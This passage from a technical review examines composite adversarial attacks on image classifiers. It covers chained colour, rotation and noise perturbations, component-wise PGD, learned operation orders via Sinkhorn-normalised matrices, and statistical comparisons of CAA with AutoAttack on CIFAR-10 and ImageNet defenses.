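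Hsiung, Tsai and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Compositional Adversarial Robustness*, chain five semantic perturbations with pixel noise and use a program to set the order. They call their method composite adversarial attack (CAA), but Mao and colleagues' policy search already has that name, so "scheduled composite attack" is a clearer label.

### Earlier combined attacks

Hosseini and Poovendran (2018), in *Semantic Adversarial Examples*, change two aspects of colour together. They convert the picture from red, green and blue to hue, saturation and value (HSV). Hue is the position on the colour wheel, saturation is the strength of the colour, and value is the largest of a pixel's red, green and blue numbers. Every pixel gets the same two shifts, and its value stays the same:

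$$x_H' = (x_H + \delta_H) \bmod 1, \qquad x_S' = \mathrm{clip}_{[0,1]}(x_S + \delta_S)$$

The modulo makes the hue wrap round, because 0 and 1 are both red. The attack needs no gradients and tries up to 1,000 random pairs of shifts per picture, starting with small changes of saturation. It lowered the accuracy of a standard CIFAR-10 network from 93.6% to 5.7%, and that of Mądry and colleagues' network, which was trained against pixel noise, from 87.3% to 8.4%, so that training gave almost no protection. *SCOOTER* (2025), a framework for having people evaluate adversarial pictures, still includes this attack as its simplest colour attack.

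Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017), in *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, rotated pictures by up to 30 degrees, shifted them by up to about a tenth of their width and height, and added l-infinity noise. They found that combining the spatial changes with the noise lowered the model's accuracy by roughly the sum of the drops that each caused alone.

*Quantifying Perceptual Distortion of Adversarial Examples* (Jordan, Manoj and colleagues, 2019) combines pixel noise with rotation, translation and flow, which bends the picture by moving each pixel a short distance. *Functional Adversarial Attacks* (Laidlaw and Feizi, 2019) combines noise and flow with recolouring. The recolouring applies one function to every pixel, so two pixels of the same colour always get the same new colour. A smoothness penalty makes similar colours change in similar ways.

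Both groups attacked CIFAR-10 networks that they had trained against pixel noise of up to 8/255. The table gives the robust accuracies.

| Attack | Jordan and colleagues | Laidlaw and Feizi |
|---|---|---|
| Pixel noise | 38.14% | 30.6% |
| Rotation and translation | 58.91% | – |
| Recolouring | – | 50.6% |
| Flow | 14.02% | 16.0% |
| Noise, rotation and translation | 18.70% | – |
| Noise and recolouring | – | 8.9% |
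| Noise and flow | 5.42% | 2.7% |
| Noise, flow and recolouring | – | 2.2% |

Each combination is stronger than any of its parts, but it also has a larger perturbation set. Both groups prove this for simple cases. Suppose an attacker may darken a whole picture by up to 10% and then change each pixel by up to eight levels. If two grey pixels have values of 100 and 200, darkening can give 90 and 180, and noise can then raise the 90 to 98. Noise alone can't lower 200 to 180, and darkening alone can't produce 98 and 180 because it scales both pixels by the same factor. *A Closer Look at Robustness to L-infinity and Spatial Perturbations* (2022) draws the same distinction between the composition of two kinds of change and their union, which contains only the pictures that either kind can produce by itself.

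Allowing a larger set of changes can strengthen an attack without making it more visible. When Jordan and colleagues allowed up to 0.4 pixels of flow as well as noise, robust accuracy on one network fell from 36.09% to 22.81%, and the pictures were slightly closer to the originals on both of the similarity measures they used.

### The six operations

The scheduled composite attack uses simpler colour changes than Laidlaw and Feizi's attack. Each semantic operation has a single parameter $\delta$ that applies to the whole picture. The table gives the intervals for $\delta$ on CIFAR-10, with pixel values scaled to between 0 and 1 and hue measured in radians. The last column gives the step size for a ten-step gradient search.

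| Operation | Result | Interval for $\delta$ | No change at | Step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hue | $\mathrm{clip}_{[0,2\pi]}(x_H + \delta)$ | $-\pi$ to $\pi$ | 0 | $\pi/4$ |
| Saturation | $\mathrm{clip}_{[0,1]}(x_S \cdot \delta)$ | 0.7 to 1.3 | 1 | 0.075 |
| Brightness | $\mathrm{clip}_{[0,1]}(x + \delta)$ | −0.2 to 0.2 | 0 | 0.05 |
| Contrast | $\mathrm{clip}_{[0,1]}(x \cdot \delta)$ | 0.7 to 1.3 | 1 | 0.075 |
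| Rotation | picture turned by $\delta$ about its centre | −10° to 10° | 0° | 2.5° |
| Pixel noise | $x + \delta$, with a separate $\delta$ for each colour value | −8/255 to 8/255 | 0 | 2/255 |

On ImageNet the noise limit is 4/255 and the other intervals are the same.

The hue interval covers the full colour circle, but the printed formula clips hues at the ends of the range, whereas Hosseini and Poovendran wrap them round. A blue pixel at 4.2 radians, shifted by 3, would stop at $2\pi$, which is red, instead of wrapping round to 0.9, an orange-yellow. Clipping would turn many different colours the same red, so the formula is probably a mistake.

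The two attacks also change saturation differently. Hsiung and colleagues multiply it, so a nearly grey pixel with a saturation of 0.05 can reach only 0.065. Hosseini and Poovendran add to it, so a shift of 0.5 would give the same pixel a strong colour. This may partly explain why their attack is so destructive.

The contrast operation multiplies every pixel value by the same factor, so black stays black and bright values change the most. With a factor of 0.7, values of 200 and 100 become 140 and 70. This reduces contrast but also darkens the picture, so the operation overlaps with the brightness change.

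For rotation, a pixel at position $(i, j)$ in a picture with centre $(c, c)$ moves to

$$i' = c + (i-c)\cos\theta + (j-c)\sin\theta, \qquad j' = c - (i-c)\sin\theta + (j-c)\cos\theta$$

At ten degrees, the corner of a CIFAR-10 picture moves by almost four pixels.

Each operation must stay within its own interval, but the chain has no overall limit like the one that Mao and colleagues enforce with re-projection. A brightness change of 0.2 alone moves pixel values by 51 levels, more than six times the usual l-infinity limit. The limit on the noise applies only to the step that adds it, so a later contrast change by a factor of 1.3 turns eight levels of noise into more than ten. The README of the released code, *Composite-adv*, describes the results as natural-looking or similar in meaning to the originals, but far from them in norm.

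### Component-wise PGD

Hsiung and colleagues choose the parameters with component-wise PGD. Ordinary PGD changes the pixel values directly, while this version changes an operation's parameter:

$$\delta_k^{t+1} = \mathrm{clip}_{[\alpha_k,\beta_k]}\left(\delta_k^{t} + \eta_k\,\mathrm{sgn}\left(\nabla_{\delta_k} L(F(A_k(x;\delta_k^{t})), y)\right)\right)$$

Here $A_k$ is the operation, $x$ is the picture it receives, and $\alpha_k$ and $\beta_k$ are the ends of its interval. The step size $\eta_k$ is $2.5(\beta_k - \alpha_k)/2T$ for $T$ steps. With ten steps, each one covers an eighth of the interval, so the search can cross the whole interval in eight steps and have two left.

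The gradient comes from the chain rule. Let $g_i$ be the gradient of the loss with respect to colour value $i$ of the changed picture. If no values hit the ends of the range, the gradients for brightness and contrast are

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial \delta_B} = \sum_i g_i, \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial \delta_C} = \sum_i g_i x_i$$

If the first sum is positive, brightening the whole picture raises the loss, so the attack increases brightness by 0.05. Pixel noise doesn't need a sum because each colour value has its own parameter, which follows its own gradient.

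Hue is harder to optimise with gradients. Laidlaw and Feizi found the derivative of the RGB-to-HSV conversion so discontinuous that they used an approximation of HSV for gradient steps. Hsiung and colleagues define hue and saturation in ordinary HSV.

The attack optimises one operation, applies it, and passes the result to the next. It therefore measures the loss for the first operation on a picture that the later ones haven't changed yet. After the last operation, it can start again with a new order, for up to five rounds in total. With six operations and ten steps each, the attack uses up to 300 gradient evaluations per picture, plus a few for choosing the order.

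In tests, the attack stops as soon as it fools the model, even if some operations haven't run. It therefore works partly as a sequence and partly as an ensemble, much like Mao and colleagues' policies. Without early stopping, the success rate falls by about two percentage points.

### One picture through three operations

Suppose the attack takes a picture of a red truck, changes its hue, rotates it and then adds noise. The model gives the class "truck" a probability of 0.93. The numbers in this example are invented.

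1. **Hue.** The shift starts at a random value, say 30 degrees, and each step is 45 degrees. The gradient is positive, so the shift goes to 75, then 120, then 165. There the gradient turns negative and the shift goes back to 120. It alternates between these two values until the tenth step, which leaves it at 120. The truck is now green, and its probability is 0.71.
2. **Rotation.** The search starts from the green truck at an angle of −4 degrees. The angle goes to −6.5 and then −9. The next step would take it to −11.5, so the attack clips it to −10, where it stays. The probability falls to 0.55.
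3. **Noise.** Starting from the tilted green truck, each step moves every colour value up or down by two levels. After four steps the model gives "truck" a probability of 0.38 and "frog" 0.47, and the attack stops.

The rotation barely moves a pixel near the centre of the truck. The pixel's red, green and blue values were 200, 40 and 40. The hue shift changed them to 40, 200 and 40, and the noise can then move the green value anywhere from 192 to 208. The red value has fallen by about 160 levels, roughly 20 times the noise limit, so PGD on the original picture could not have produced the final one.

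The example also shows the drawback of choosing one parameter at a time. A hue shift of 165 degrees might have made the noise more effective, but the attack fixed the hue before adding any noise.

### Joint against separate optimisation

An alternative is to update all the parameters at every step, using the loss on the fully transformed image. Hsiung and colleagues tested this and call it Ensemble-PGD, although it is a single chain, not an ensemble. The table compares attack success rates on two CIFAR-10 ResNet-50 networks.

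| Operations | Noise-trained, joint | Noise-trained, one at a time | Undefended, joint | Undefended, one at a time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hue, saturation, noise | 43.2% | 64.6% | 96.4% | 100% |
| Hue, rotation, noise | 54.7% | 78.4% | 91.4% | 100% |
| Brightness, contrast, noise | 57.9% | 78.0% | 99.4% | 100% |
| Five semantic operations | 46.3% | 75.5% | 30.9% | 53.6% |
| All six, random order | 57.7% | 87.6% | 80.7% | 100% |
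| All six, scheduled order | 72.0% | 95.8% | 91.5% | 100% |

Across 12 networks and seven attacks, optimising the operations one at a time was stronger in 83 of 84 comparisons and 0.3 points weaker in the other.

Both methods use the same operations, intervals and possible orders, so they search the same perturbation set. The gap between 72.0% and 95.8% therefore comes entirely from how well they search it. A tester using the joint method would have estimated the noise-trained network's robust accuracy at about 24%, when the true figure is at most 3.7%.

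The joint search can fail badly, as it did on the undefended network. Noise alone fools that network on every picture, and the joint attack could have done the same by leaving its other five parameters at "no change", but with a random order it succeeded on only 80.7% of pictures.

Hsiung and colleagues suggest that the joint method has too many variables to optimise at once, but that can't be the whole explanation, because the semantic operations add only five parameters to the 3,072 that the noise already has on CIFAR-10. A more likely problem is that the parameters interfere with one another. For example, increasing brightness or contrast alone might raise the loss, while increasing both at once could turn large areas white and lower it. Every change of hue or angle also alters the picture that the attack fitted the noise to. When the operations take turns, each gradient is based on a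 picture that already includes the earlier changes.

The joint version may also have used less computation. Ten joint steps take ten gradient evaluations, while ten steps for each of six operations take 60. Hsiung and colleagues say they repeated the same experiments but don't give a step count for the joint version.

Joint optimisation can work with more, smaller steps. Jordan and colleagues optimised all their parameters together, as did Laidlaw and Feizi, and their combinations beat the single attacks in the first table. They used Adam, an optimiser that adapts the step size for each parameter, for at least 100 steps in the first case and 300 in the second. Laidlaw and Feizi's recolouring function alone has about 49,000 parameters. When they cut the search to 100 steps, robust accuracy on one well-defended network rose from 22.0% to 29.0% under recolouring and noise, but by only 0.2 points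 under noise alone.

Even 300 steps were sometimes too few. On a network that Laidlaw and Feizi had trained against recolouring and noise, flow alone lowered accuracy to 2.7%, but flow, recolouring and noise together lowered it only to 4.6%. The combined attack could have produced every picture that flow alone produced, so its search must have missed some that fooled the network.

The results are therefore evidence against joint optimisation with a few large steps, but weaker evidence against joint optimisation in general. A sensible next test would optimise the operations one at a time and then refine all the parameters together. If the attack kept every successful picture from the first stage, the joint refinement couldn't make it weaker.

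### Gradient steps against a grid

With so few semantic parameters, an attacker could also try a grid of values. A grid with $K$ values for each of $N$ operations needs $K^N$ trials for one ordering of the operations. Component-wise PGD needs $N \times T \times R$ gradient evaluations, where $T$ is the number of steps per operation and $R$ is the number of starting points.

Hsiung and colleagues compared the gradient method with grid search on the five semantic operations, applied in one fixed order. With ten steps and five starting points, the gradient method takes 5 × 10 × 5 = 250 evaluations. A grid with ten values per operation takes 10⁵ = 100,000 trials, which is about 200 times as much computation even though a trial needs no backward pass. The gradient method also had the higher success rate. A grid with three values per operation would take 243 trials, but it would test the full circle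 of hues at only three points. Adding pixel noise to the grid is infeasible, because the 3,072 noise parameters would bring the number of trials to more than $10^{3000}$.

Engstrom and colleagues got the opposite result for rotation and translation. They compared gradient steps with a grid search and with the worst of ten random choices. The table gives the robust accuracy of two CIFAR-10 networks.

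| Search | Work per picture | Standard network | Noise-trained network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient steps | 200 gradient evaluations | 62.69% | 33.24% |
| Worst of ten random choices | 10 forward passes | 20.13% | 19.38% |
| Grid | 775 forward passes | 2.80% | 6.02% |

Ten random guesses worked better than 200 gradient steps on both networks. When Engstrom and colleagues plotted the loss against angle and shift, they found many low local maxima, where a gradient search gets stuck. A grid search was practical because it covered only three parameters, with 31 angles and five shifts in each direction.

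Step size may partly explain why the two results differ. Engstrom and colleagues used steps of 1% of each parameter's range, small enough for the search to get stuck at the nearest peak in the loss. Component-wise PGD uses steps of 12.5%, so it can jump over narrow peaks, and its five starting points give it more chances to find a strong attack. With early stopping, it succeeds if any value it tries fools the model. For a single parameter such as the angle, it resembles a coarse scan that uses the gradient only to choose the direction of each step.

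Scanning one operation at a time without gradients would better test whether the gradients help. An attacker could try ten values of hue, keep the one on which the model does worst, then try ten values of saturation on the result, and so on. Five operations would take 50 forward passes, and five repeats in different orders would take 250. Unlike the full grid, this scan would take less compute than component-wise PGD.

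## Choosing the order of the operations

The scheduled composite attack of Hsiung and colleagues runs each of its six operations once per round, which allows 6! = 720 orders. With ten steps per operation, one order takes 60 gradient evaluations per picture, so trying all 720 would take 43,200. The attack instead starts with one order and uses gradients to revise it after each round.

### What changes when two operations swap places

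Swapping two operations can change which pictures the chain can produce. When a program rotates a picture, most of the new pixels fall between old ones, so the program computes their values by averaging the neighbours. If noise has raised one value by eight levels and lowered the next by eight, the noise cancels out in a new pixel halfway between them, whereas noise added after the rotation keeps its full strength.

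The order also affects the search, because component-wise PGD optimises each operation on the image that the earlier operations produced. If the attack adds noise before shifting the hue, it fits the noise to colours that the shift then changes.

Hsiung and colleagues paired each semantic operation with pixel noise and ran the pair in both orders. The table gives attack success rates on an ImageNet ResNet-50 trained against l-infinity noise.

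| Semantic operation | Before the noise | After the noise |
|---|---|---|
| Hue | 72.3% | 64.6% |
| Saturation | 52.4% | 49.1% |
| Rotation | 60.6% | 52.5% |
| Brightness | 56.5% | 50.9% |
| Contrast | 58.2% | 48.8% |

The brightness result is the most informative. Brightness and noise both add something to each pixel value, so applying them in either order can produce the same pictures, except where brightening or darkening pushes values out of range and clipping erases the noise. The success rates still differ by almost six percentage points, and most of that difference probably comes from the search.

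Adding the noise last was also better on the two other defended networks in the test, although the difference for hue was only 0.1 points on one of them. This makes sense, since noise has a separate parameter for every colour value and can adapt to the changes made by the other operations. A simple rule would be to put the noise last and shuffle the rest, which leaves 120 orders. Hsiung and colleagues compare their learned order only with random ones, so it's unclear how much of the learned order's advantage this rule would capture.

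### Learning the order with a matrix of weights

Swapping two operations is a discrete change, so it has no gradient. Hsiung and colleagues address this with a scheduling matrix $Z$, which has a row for each position in the chain and a column for each operation. The entry $z_{ij}$ is the weight of operation $j$ in position $i$, and every row and column sums to 1. An actual order is represented by a matrix with a single 1 in each row and column and zeros elsewhere.

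After a round of component-wise PGD, the attack builds a blended picture called the surrogate image. In each position, it applies every operation to the current picture and averages the results using that row's weights:

$$x^{i}_{\mathrm{surr}} = \sum_{j=1}^{n} z_{ij}\, A_j\!\left(x^{i-1}_{\mathrm{surr}};\ \delta_j\right), \qquad x^{0}_{\mathrm{surr}} = x$$

Suppose one operation adds 20 to every value and another multiplies every value by 1.3. A value of 100 becomes 156 if the addition comes first and 150 if the multiplication comes first. If the first row of the matrix is (0.59, 0.41) and the second is (0.41, 0.59), with addition in the first column, the first position gives 0.59 × 120 + 0.41 × 130, or about 124. The second position starts from that value and gives 0.41 × 144 + 0.59 × 161, or about 154, which is between the results of the two real orders.

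The blend is a crude approximation of a real chain. Multiplying out the weights shows that nearly half of this blend comes from adding twice or multiplying twice, which the attack never does within a round. With six equally weighted operations, only 720 of the 46,656 possible chains use every operation once, so they make up about 1.5% of the blend. Mixing rotated and unrotated pictures also produces something like a double exposure, and the gradient at such a picture might be a poor guide to the best order.

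The attack runs the surrogate image through the network, computes the gradient of the loss with respect to all the weights, and updates the matrix:

$$Z^{t} = \mathcal{S}\left(\exp\left(Z^{t-1} + \frac{\partial L(F(x_{\mathrm{surr}}), y)}{\partial Z^{t-1}}\right)\right)$$

A weight increases relative to the others if having more of that operation in that position would raise the loss. The entrywise exponential makes every number positive, and Sinkhorn normalisation, $\mathcal{S}$, makes each row and column sum to 1 again.

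The update as printed moves the matrix towards equal weights even when the gradient is zero, although the matrix should then stay the same. A two-operation matrix with 1s on the diagonal would go to 0.73 on the diagonal after one update and 0.61 after two. So the schedule gradually loses what was learned in earlier rounds unless new gradients keep reinforcing it. Taking the logarithm of $Z$ before adding the gradient would prevent this.

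### Sinkhorn normalisation

Sinkhorn normalisation divides each row by its sum, then each column by its sum, and repeats. Fixing the columns upsets the rows again, but by less each time. Here is how it works on a small matrix:

$$\begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix} \xrightarrow{\text{rows}} \begin{pmatrix} 0.667 & 0.333 \\ 0.5 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix} \xrightarrow{\text{columns}} \begin{pmatrix} 0.571 & 0.4 \\ 0.429 & 0.6 \end{pmatrix} \xrightarrow{\text{rows}} \begin{pmatrix} 0.588 & 0.412 \\ 0.417 & 0.583 \end{pmatrix}$$

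The limit is about

$$\begin{pmatrix} 0.59 & 0.41 \\ 0.41 & 0.59 \end{pmatrix}$$

We can find the limit without iterating. Multiplying a row or column by a constant doesn't change the ratio $z_{11}z_{22}/(z_{12}z_{21})$, which starts at 2. In the limit, both diagonal entries equal some number $a$ and the other two equal $1-a$, so $a^2/(1-a)^2 = 2$ and $a = \sqrt{2}/(1+\sqrt{2}) \approx 0.586$. The procedure works for any square matrix of positive numbers. Hsiung and colleagues stop it after 20 steps.

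### From weights back to an order

The attack still needs an actual order for its next round. Hsiung and colleagues say they use the Hungarian algorithm, which assigns each operation to a different position so that the total weight is as high as possible. But the formula they print, $\pi_t(j) = \arg\max \mathbf{z}_j$, just takes the largest entry in each row. The two rules can disagree, as in this invented matrix:

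| Position | Hue | Rotation | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.55 |

Choosing the largest entry for each position gives hue, hue and noise, so the chain would never rotate the picture. The Hungarian algorithm gives hue, rotation and noise, with a total weight of 1.40.

The difference could affect the threat model. If the row-wise rule picked noise twice and the attack allowed the full limit each time, the noise could reach 16/255, and the learned order might do better only because it had a larger perturbation set. The README of the released code, *Composite-adv*, lists fixed, random and scheduled orders as options but doesn't explain the assignment step. A patent on the method, *Composite adversarial attack model training for neural networks* (Chen, Chung and colleagues, 2026), claims Sinkhorn normalisation followed by "a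 Hungarian assignment process". The inventors include all four researchers who published the attack, so the printed formula is probably a loose description and each operation probably runs once per round.

### Random against learned order

The table compares robust accuracy under random and learned orders. "Noise-trained" means trained to withstand l-infinity noise.

| Network | Five semantic operations, random | Five semantic operations, learned | All six, random | All six, learned |
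|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, undefended ResNet-50 | 59.7% | 44.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| CIFAR-10, noise-trained ResNet-50 | 31.5% | 21.3% | 10.8% | 3.7% |
| ImageNet, noise-trained ResNet-50 | 14.0% | 9.0% | 7.1% | 2.8% |
| SVHN, noise-trained WideResNet-34 | 47.3% | 34.7% | 22.6% | 10.6% |

Averaged over Hsiung and colleagues' networks, the learned order raised the success rate by about nine points on CIFAR-10 and seven on ImageNet. They repeated the six-operation CIFAR-10 comparison ten times with different starting values and found the difference statistically significant. The learned order also does better when the chain contains no noise, so its advantage doesn't come only from putting the noise last.

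A random order can be any of the 720 permutations, so both variants have the same perturbation set, and learning the order must make the search of that set more effective. The choice of order also affects which defenses look strongest. Hsiung and colleagues ranked ten leading CIFAR-10 defenses under each variant and found a rank correlation of only 0.16, where 1 would mean identical rankings.

The fairness of the comparison depends on how many orders each variant tries. In the printed algorithm, the random variant shuffles a new order after every round, and the tests allow up to five rounds. Each variant would then try at most five orders per picture, less than 1% of all possible orders.

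Because of early stopping, a picture counts as broken if any of the five orders works. Early stopping adds only about two points. If the attack would otherwise keep only its final picture, then trying several orders and keeping the first success accounts for only those two points, and the rest of the learned order's advantage must come from better orders. But Hsiung and colleagues don't say which networks or operations the two-point figure covers.

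### Policies that repeat an operation

*Multi-objective Evolutionary Search of Variable-length Composite Semantic Perturbations* (Sun, Yao and colleagues, 2023) allows the same operation to run several times. Its policies use the five semantic operations, but not pixel noise, and can be up to eight operations long. Repeated uses of an operation split its original interval, so two rotations are each limited to five degrees in either direction and together stay within ten.

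Splitting an operation's range between repeated uses isn't exact for operations that multiply. Applying contrast twice, with half the original range each time, allows a combined factor of 1.15 × 1.15 = 1.32, slightly above the original limit of 1.3. Rotating twice also averages neighbouring pixels twice, which blurs the picture slightly more than rotating once. Both effects make the perturbation set slightly larger.

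Five operations and five to eight places give 487,500 possible policies, compared with 120 orders when each operation runs once. Sun and colleagues search them with NSGA-II, the genetic algorithm that Mao and colleagues use. The first objective is again robust accuracy, but the second is the l2 distance between the original and changed pictures, as a measure of how natural the result looks. The search runs for 20 generations with a population of 20, and scores each policy on 500 CIFAR-10 or 100 ImageNet pictures.

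After every generation, the algorithm picks a policy at random from the best front and tries to improve it with neighbourhood search:

1. It replaces the operation in one position with each of the other four and keeps the best result if it beats the current policy.
2. It does the same for the remaining positions, and goes through the policy again until no single replacement helps.
3. It appends a random operation, unless the policy already has eight, and repeats the first two steps on the longer policy.
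4. It returns the best policy of any length it has tried.

Here "best" means the lowest sum of robust accuracy and weighted l2 distance. Sun and colleagues set the weight to 1.

They searched on an undefended VGG19 network and picked one policy by hand from the resulting trade-off curve. For CIFAR-10, they chose rotation, saturation, hue, saturation, contrast, rotation and brightness. They ran this policy unchanged on four other undefended networks and compared it with Hsiung and colleagues' five-operation chain. They also tried a version of each attack that reorders the operations for every batch of images. The table shows averages over all five networks.

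| Operations | Order | Robust accuracy | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each of the five once | Fixed | 48.2% | 117 seconds |
| Searched policy of seven | Fixed | 31.1% | 92 seconds |
| Each of the five once | Learned for each batch | 24.0% | 1,190 seconds |
| Searched policy of seven | Learned for each batch | 14.1% | 924 seconds |

The searched policy runs faster because it takes one gradient step per operation, for a total of seven, while the five-operation chain takes two per operation, for a total of ten. Both use far fewer steps per operation than the ten that Hsiung and colleagues use. The results therefore show that repeating operations helps when the attack has very few steps, and the advantage might shrink with a normal number of steps.

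The fixed five-operation chain is also a weak baseline, since it runs the operations in the order the researchers list them. A further test on a defended ImageNet network gives a better idea of how much order and repetition each contribute.

| Search method | Each operation once | Repeats allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Random search | 50.8% | 38.6% |
| Neighbourhood search | 46.5% | 30.8% |

When each operation ran once, better search lowered robust accuracy by 4.3 points. Allowing repeats lowered it by 12.2 points under random search and 15.7 points under neighbourhood search, so repeats mattered more than order.

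The eight-operation policy credited to random search in that table is suspicious because it is identical to the one that the full evolutionary search found for ImageNet on VGG19. There are 390,625 policies of that length, so a random search is very unlikely to have found the same one by chance. Perhaps Sun and colleagues reused the VGG19 policy. If so, the difference between 38.6% and 30.8% would mean that an attacker gains nearly eight points by searching on the target network instead of reusing an existing policy. Mao and colleagues gained less than 0.2 points by searching again on new l-infinity defenses.

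### Why would repeating an operation help?

Sun and colleagues think repeating an operation helps mainly because each use begins at a random value, which gives the gradient search more chances to avoid a poor local maximum. They tested this on a defended network with rotation alone, taking one gradient step each time. Robust accuracy was 61.6% with one rotation, 61.0% with two and 60.3% with three.

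The step size offers another explanation. Under Hsiung and colleagues' rule, one step is 1.25 times as long as the whole interval, so it always ends at one of the limits. If Sun and colleagues kept that rule, one rotation would finish at −10 or 10 degrees. Three rotations of up to 3.3 degrees each could also add up to about −3.3 or 3.3 degrees. Repeating the operation or taking more steps would then simply give the attack more angles to choose from.

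In either case, repeating rotation alone gained only 1.3 points, much less than repeats gained in a full chain. The different networks and operations may explain some of this gap, but a full chain also lets the attack return to an operation after others have changed the picture, which partly makes up for choosing one parameter at a time. In the CIFAR-10 policy, for example, the attack adjusts saturation, shifts the hue, and then adjusts saturation again to suit the new colours.

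### One order per batch or one policy for everything?

A single policy uses the same order for every picture, so it is bound to miss some. If one order breaks 60 of 100 pictures and another breaks 60 that include the remaining 40, a fixed policy can break only 60, while a method that picks the right order for each picture could break all 100. Hsiung and colleagues' method is less flexible during training, because all the pictures in a batch share one order. Sun and colleagues say the learned order in their tests also adapts to the batch.

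Even so, learning the order for each batch gave a stronger attack than the fixed searched policy on all five CIFAR-10 networks. Average robust accuracy was 24.0% with the learned order and 31.1% with the searched policy, but learning the order took 13 times as long. In that time, a tester could have run the searched policy 13 times from different random starts and counted every success, which might have lowered robust accuracy as much.

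The running times also cast some doubt on the earlier comparison between random and learned orders. On CIFAR-10, the five-operation chain took between 7.5 and 11 times as long with a learned order as with a fixed one. That would be surprising if the fixed chain also had up to five rounds, so the fixed chain probably had only one. If Hsiung and colleagues' random variant also had only one round, despite what the printed algorithm shows, part of the learned order's advantage would come from the extra rounds.

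Sun and colleagues' times exclude the search for the policy, in which the genetic algorithm scores 420 policies and the neighbourhood searches score at least 640 more. The time for the full VGG19 test suggests that scoring one policy on 500 pictures should take a little over two seconds, so the whole search would take at least 40 minutes. Running the finished policy on all five networks takes another eight minutes. Learning the order for each batch took 99 minutes across the same networks, so a searched policy could save time for a tester with several models to check.

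The learned schedule requires gradients through every operation, while an evolutionary search needs only a score, so it can include operations with no useful gradient, such as JPEG compression. The two methods can also work together, as in the last row of the CIFAR-10 table. There the schedule reorders the policy, so the evolutionary search presumably contributes mainly the choice of which operations to repeat.

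A small set of fixed orders would be a useful compromise. With five operations, a tester could run all 120 orders on a few hundred pictures, record which pictures each order successfully attacks, and use AutoAE's greedy rule to pick five orders that complement one another. If those five did as well as five rounds of the learned schedule, the scheduling matrix would be unnecessary for chains this short.

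## Do composed attacks beat their strongest component within one norm limit?

A chain of attacks that projects its accumulated perturbation back within the norm limit may use the same set of perturbations as any component with that limit, so it can beat its strongest component only by searching that set better.

Mao and colleagues' policy beats MultiTargeted, the strongest attack in CAA's l-infinity pool, within the same norm limit. Yet they write that MultiTargeted is guaranteed to find the highest possible loss because it tries every wrong class. If that were true of their networks, no chain within the limit could beat it, so the guarantee must depend on conditions that these networks don't meet.

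CAA's search space includes each attack on its own, so an exhaustive search would return a policy at least as strong as the best single attack, but this is guaranteed only on the images used for the search. If a chain broke 2,010 of 4,000 search images and the best single attack broke 2,004, the search would pick the chain, but the single attack might still do better on new images.

A search that tries only a few hundred policies doesn't have even that guarantee. Yao and colleagues included all four of AutoAttack's attacks in A³'s search space, but A³'s final ensemble was weaker than AutoAttack on three of 24 models, by up to 0.37 points.

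### The CIFAR-10 results

Mao and colleagues searched for the best single attack in their pool, the best ensemble and the best chain. The table compares these with other attacks on an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, at a limit of 8/255.

| Attack | Gradient evaluations per picture | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| PGD, ten restarts | 1,000 | 51.95% |
| Croce and Hein's PGD, ten restarts | 1,000 | 51.27% |
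| Best single attack in the pool (MultiTargeted) | 900 | 50.12% |
| FAB | 1,350 | 49.81% |
| Best ensemble from the pool | 800 | 49.58% |
| ODI-PGD, 20 restarts | 3,200 | 49.37% |
| AutoAttack | 4,850 | 49.25% |
| CAA | 800 | 49.18% |

ODI-PGD begins each run with ten steps that push the model's outputs in a random direction, followed by 150 steps of PGD.

On these figures, CAA broke 94 more of the 10,000 test images than its strongest component did, with slightly less computation. It broke 40 more than the ensemble did, with the same computation. The search used training images, so picking the best of several hundred policies didn't inflate the results on the separate test images.

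The same policy, run unchanged, also did better than the best single attack and the ensemble on six other defenses.

| Defense | Best single attack | Ensemble | AutoAttack | CAA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRADES | 52.01% | 51.51% | 51.28% | 51.19% |
| AdvPT | 55.23% | 55.02% | 54.92% | 54.82% |
| MMA | 41.85% | 41.56% | 41.44% | 40.87% |
| JEM | 9.12% | 8.33% | 8.15% | 7.47% |
| PCL | 0.84% | 0.73% | 0.28% | 0.00% |
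| Carmon and colleagues | 60.74% | 60.12% | 59.53% | 59.45% |

Averaged over all seven networks, the ensemble lowered robust accuracy by 0.44 points more than the best single attack, and CAA lowered it by another 0.55 points. So running different attacks side by side, without chaining them, achieves nearly half of CAA's advantage over the best single attack.

The comparison leaves out the search, which takes roughly 1.3 billion gradient evaluations. Running CAA instead of AutoAttack saves 40.5 million evaluations on the full test set, so a tester would have to run the policy on more than 30 models to save as many evaluations as the search used.

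### Is a lead of seven images meaningful?

CAA leads AutoAttack by 0.07 percentage points on the first network, a net difference of seven images out of 10,000. CAA might have broken every image that AutoAttack broke plus seven more, or it might have broken 107 that AutoAttack missed and missed 100 that AutoAttack broke.

A paired test such as McNemar's takes this into account. It ignores the images on which both attacks succeed or both fail, and calculates the probability that tossing a fair coin for each remaining image would give a split at least as uneven. The table shows this probability for some splits that all give a lead of seven.

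| Images only CAA breaks | Images only AutoAttack breaks | Two-sided p-value |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0 | 0.016 |
| 8 | 1 | 0.039 |
| 9 | 2 | 0.065 |
| 17 | 10 | 0.25 |

The lead would be significant at the 5% level only if AutoAttack broke at most one image that CAA missed. The test requires both attacks' results on each image, not just the two accuracies.

The leads over the pool's own attacks are less likely to be noise. The 40-image lead over the ensemble would be significant unless the two attacks had different outcomes on more than about 400 images. For the 94-image lead over MultiTargeted, that threshold is more than 2,000 images. Neither lead would be significant in an unpaired test, because the standard error of each accuracy is about half a percentage point.

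McNemar's test accounts only for the choice of images, but the attacks' results also vary from run to run because PGD starts at a random point. Yao and colleagues ran A³ three times on the same models and report a standard deviation below 0.2 points. That bound is nearly three times CAA's lead over AutoAttack. CAA may vary less than A³ when its policy is fixed, but confirming a lead of seven images would still require several runs with different random seeds.

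The stronger evidence is that one CAA policy beat AutoAttack on all seven networks. If each attack were equally likely to win on each network, CAA would win all seven about once in 128 times, although the tests aren't fully independent because they use the same images and policy. The leads are also uneven, at 57 images on MMA and 68 on JEM but only seven to ten on four others.

### How strong was the strongest component?

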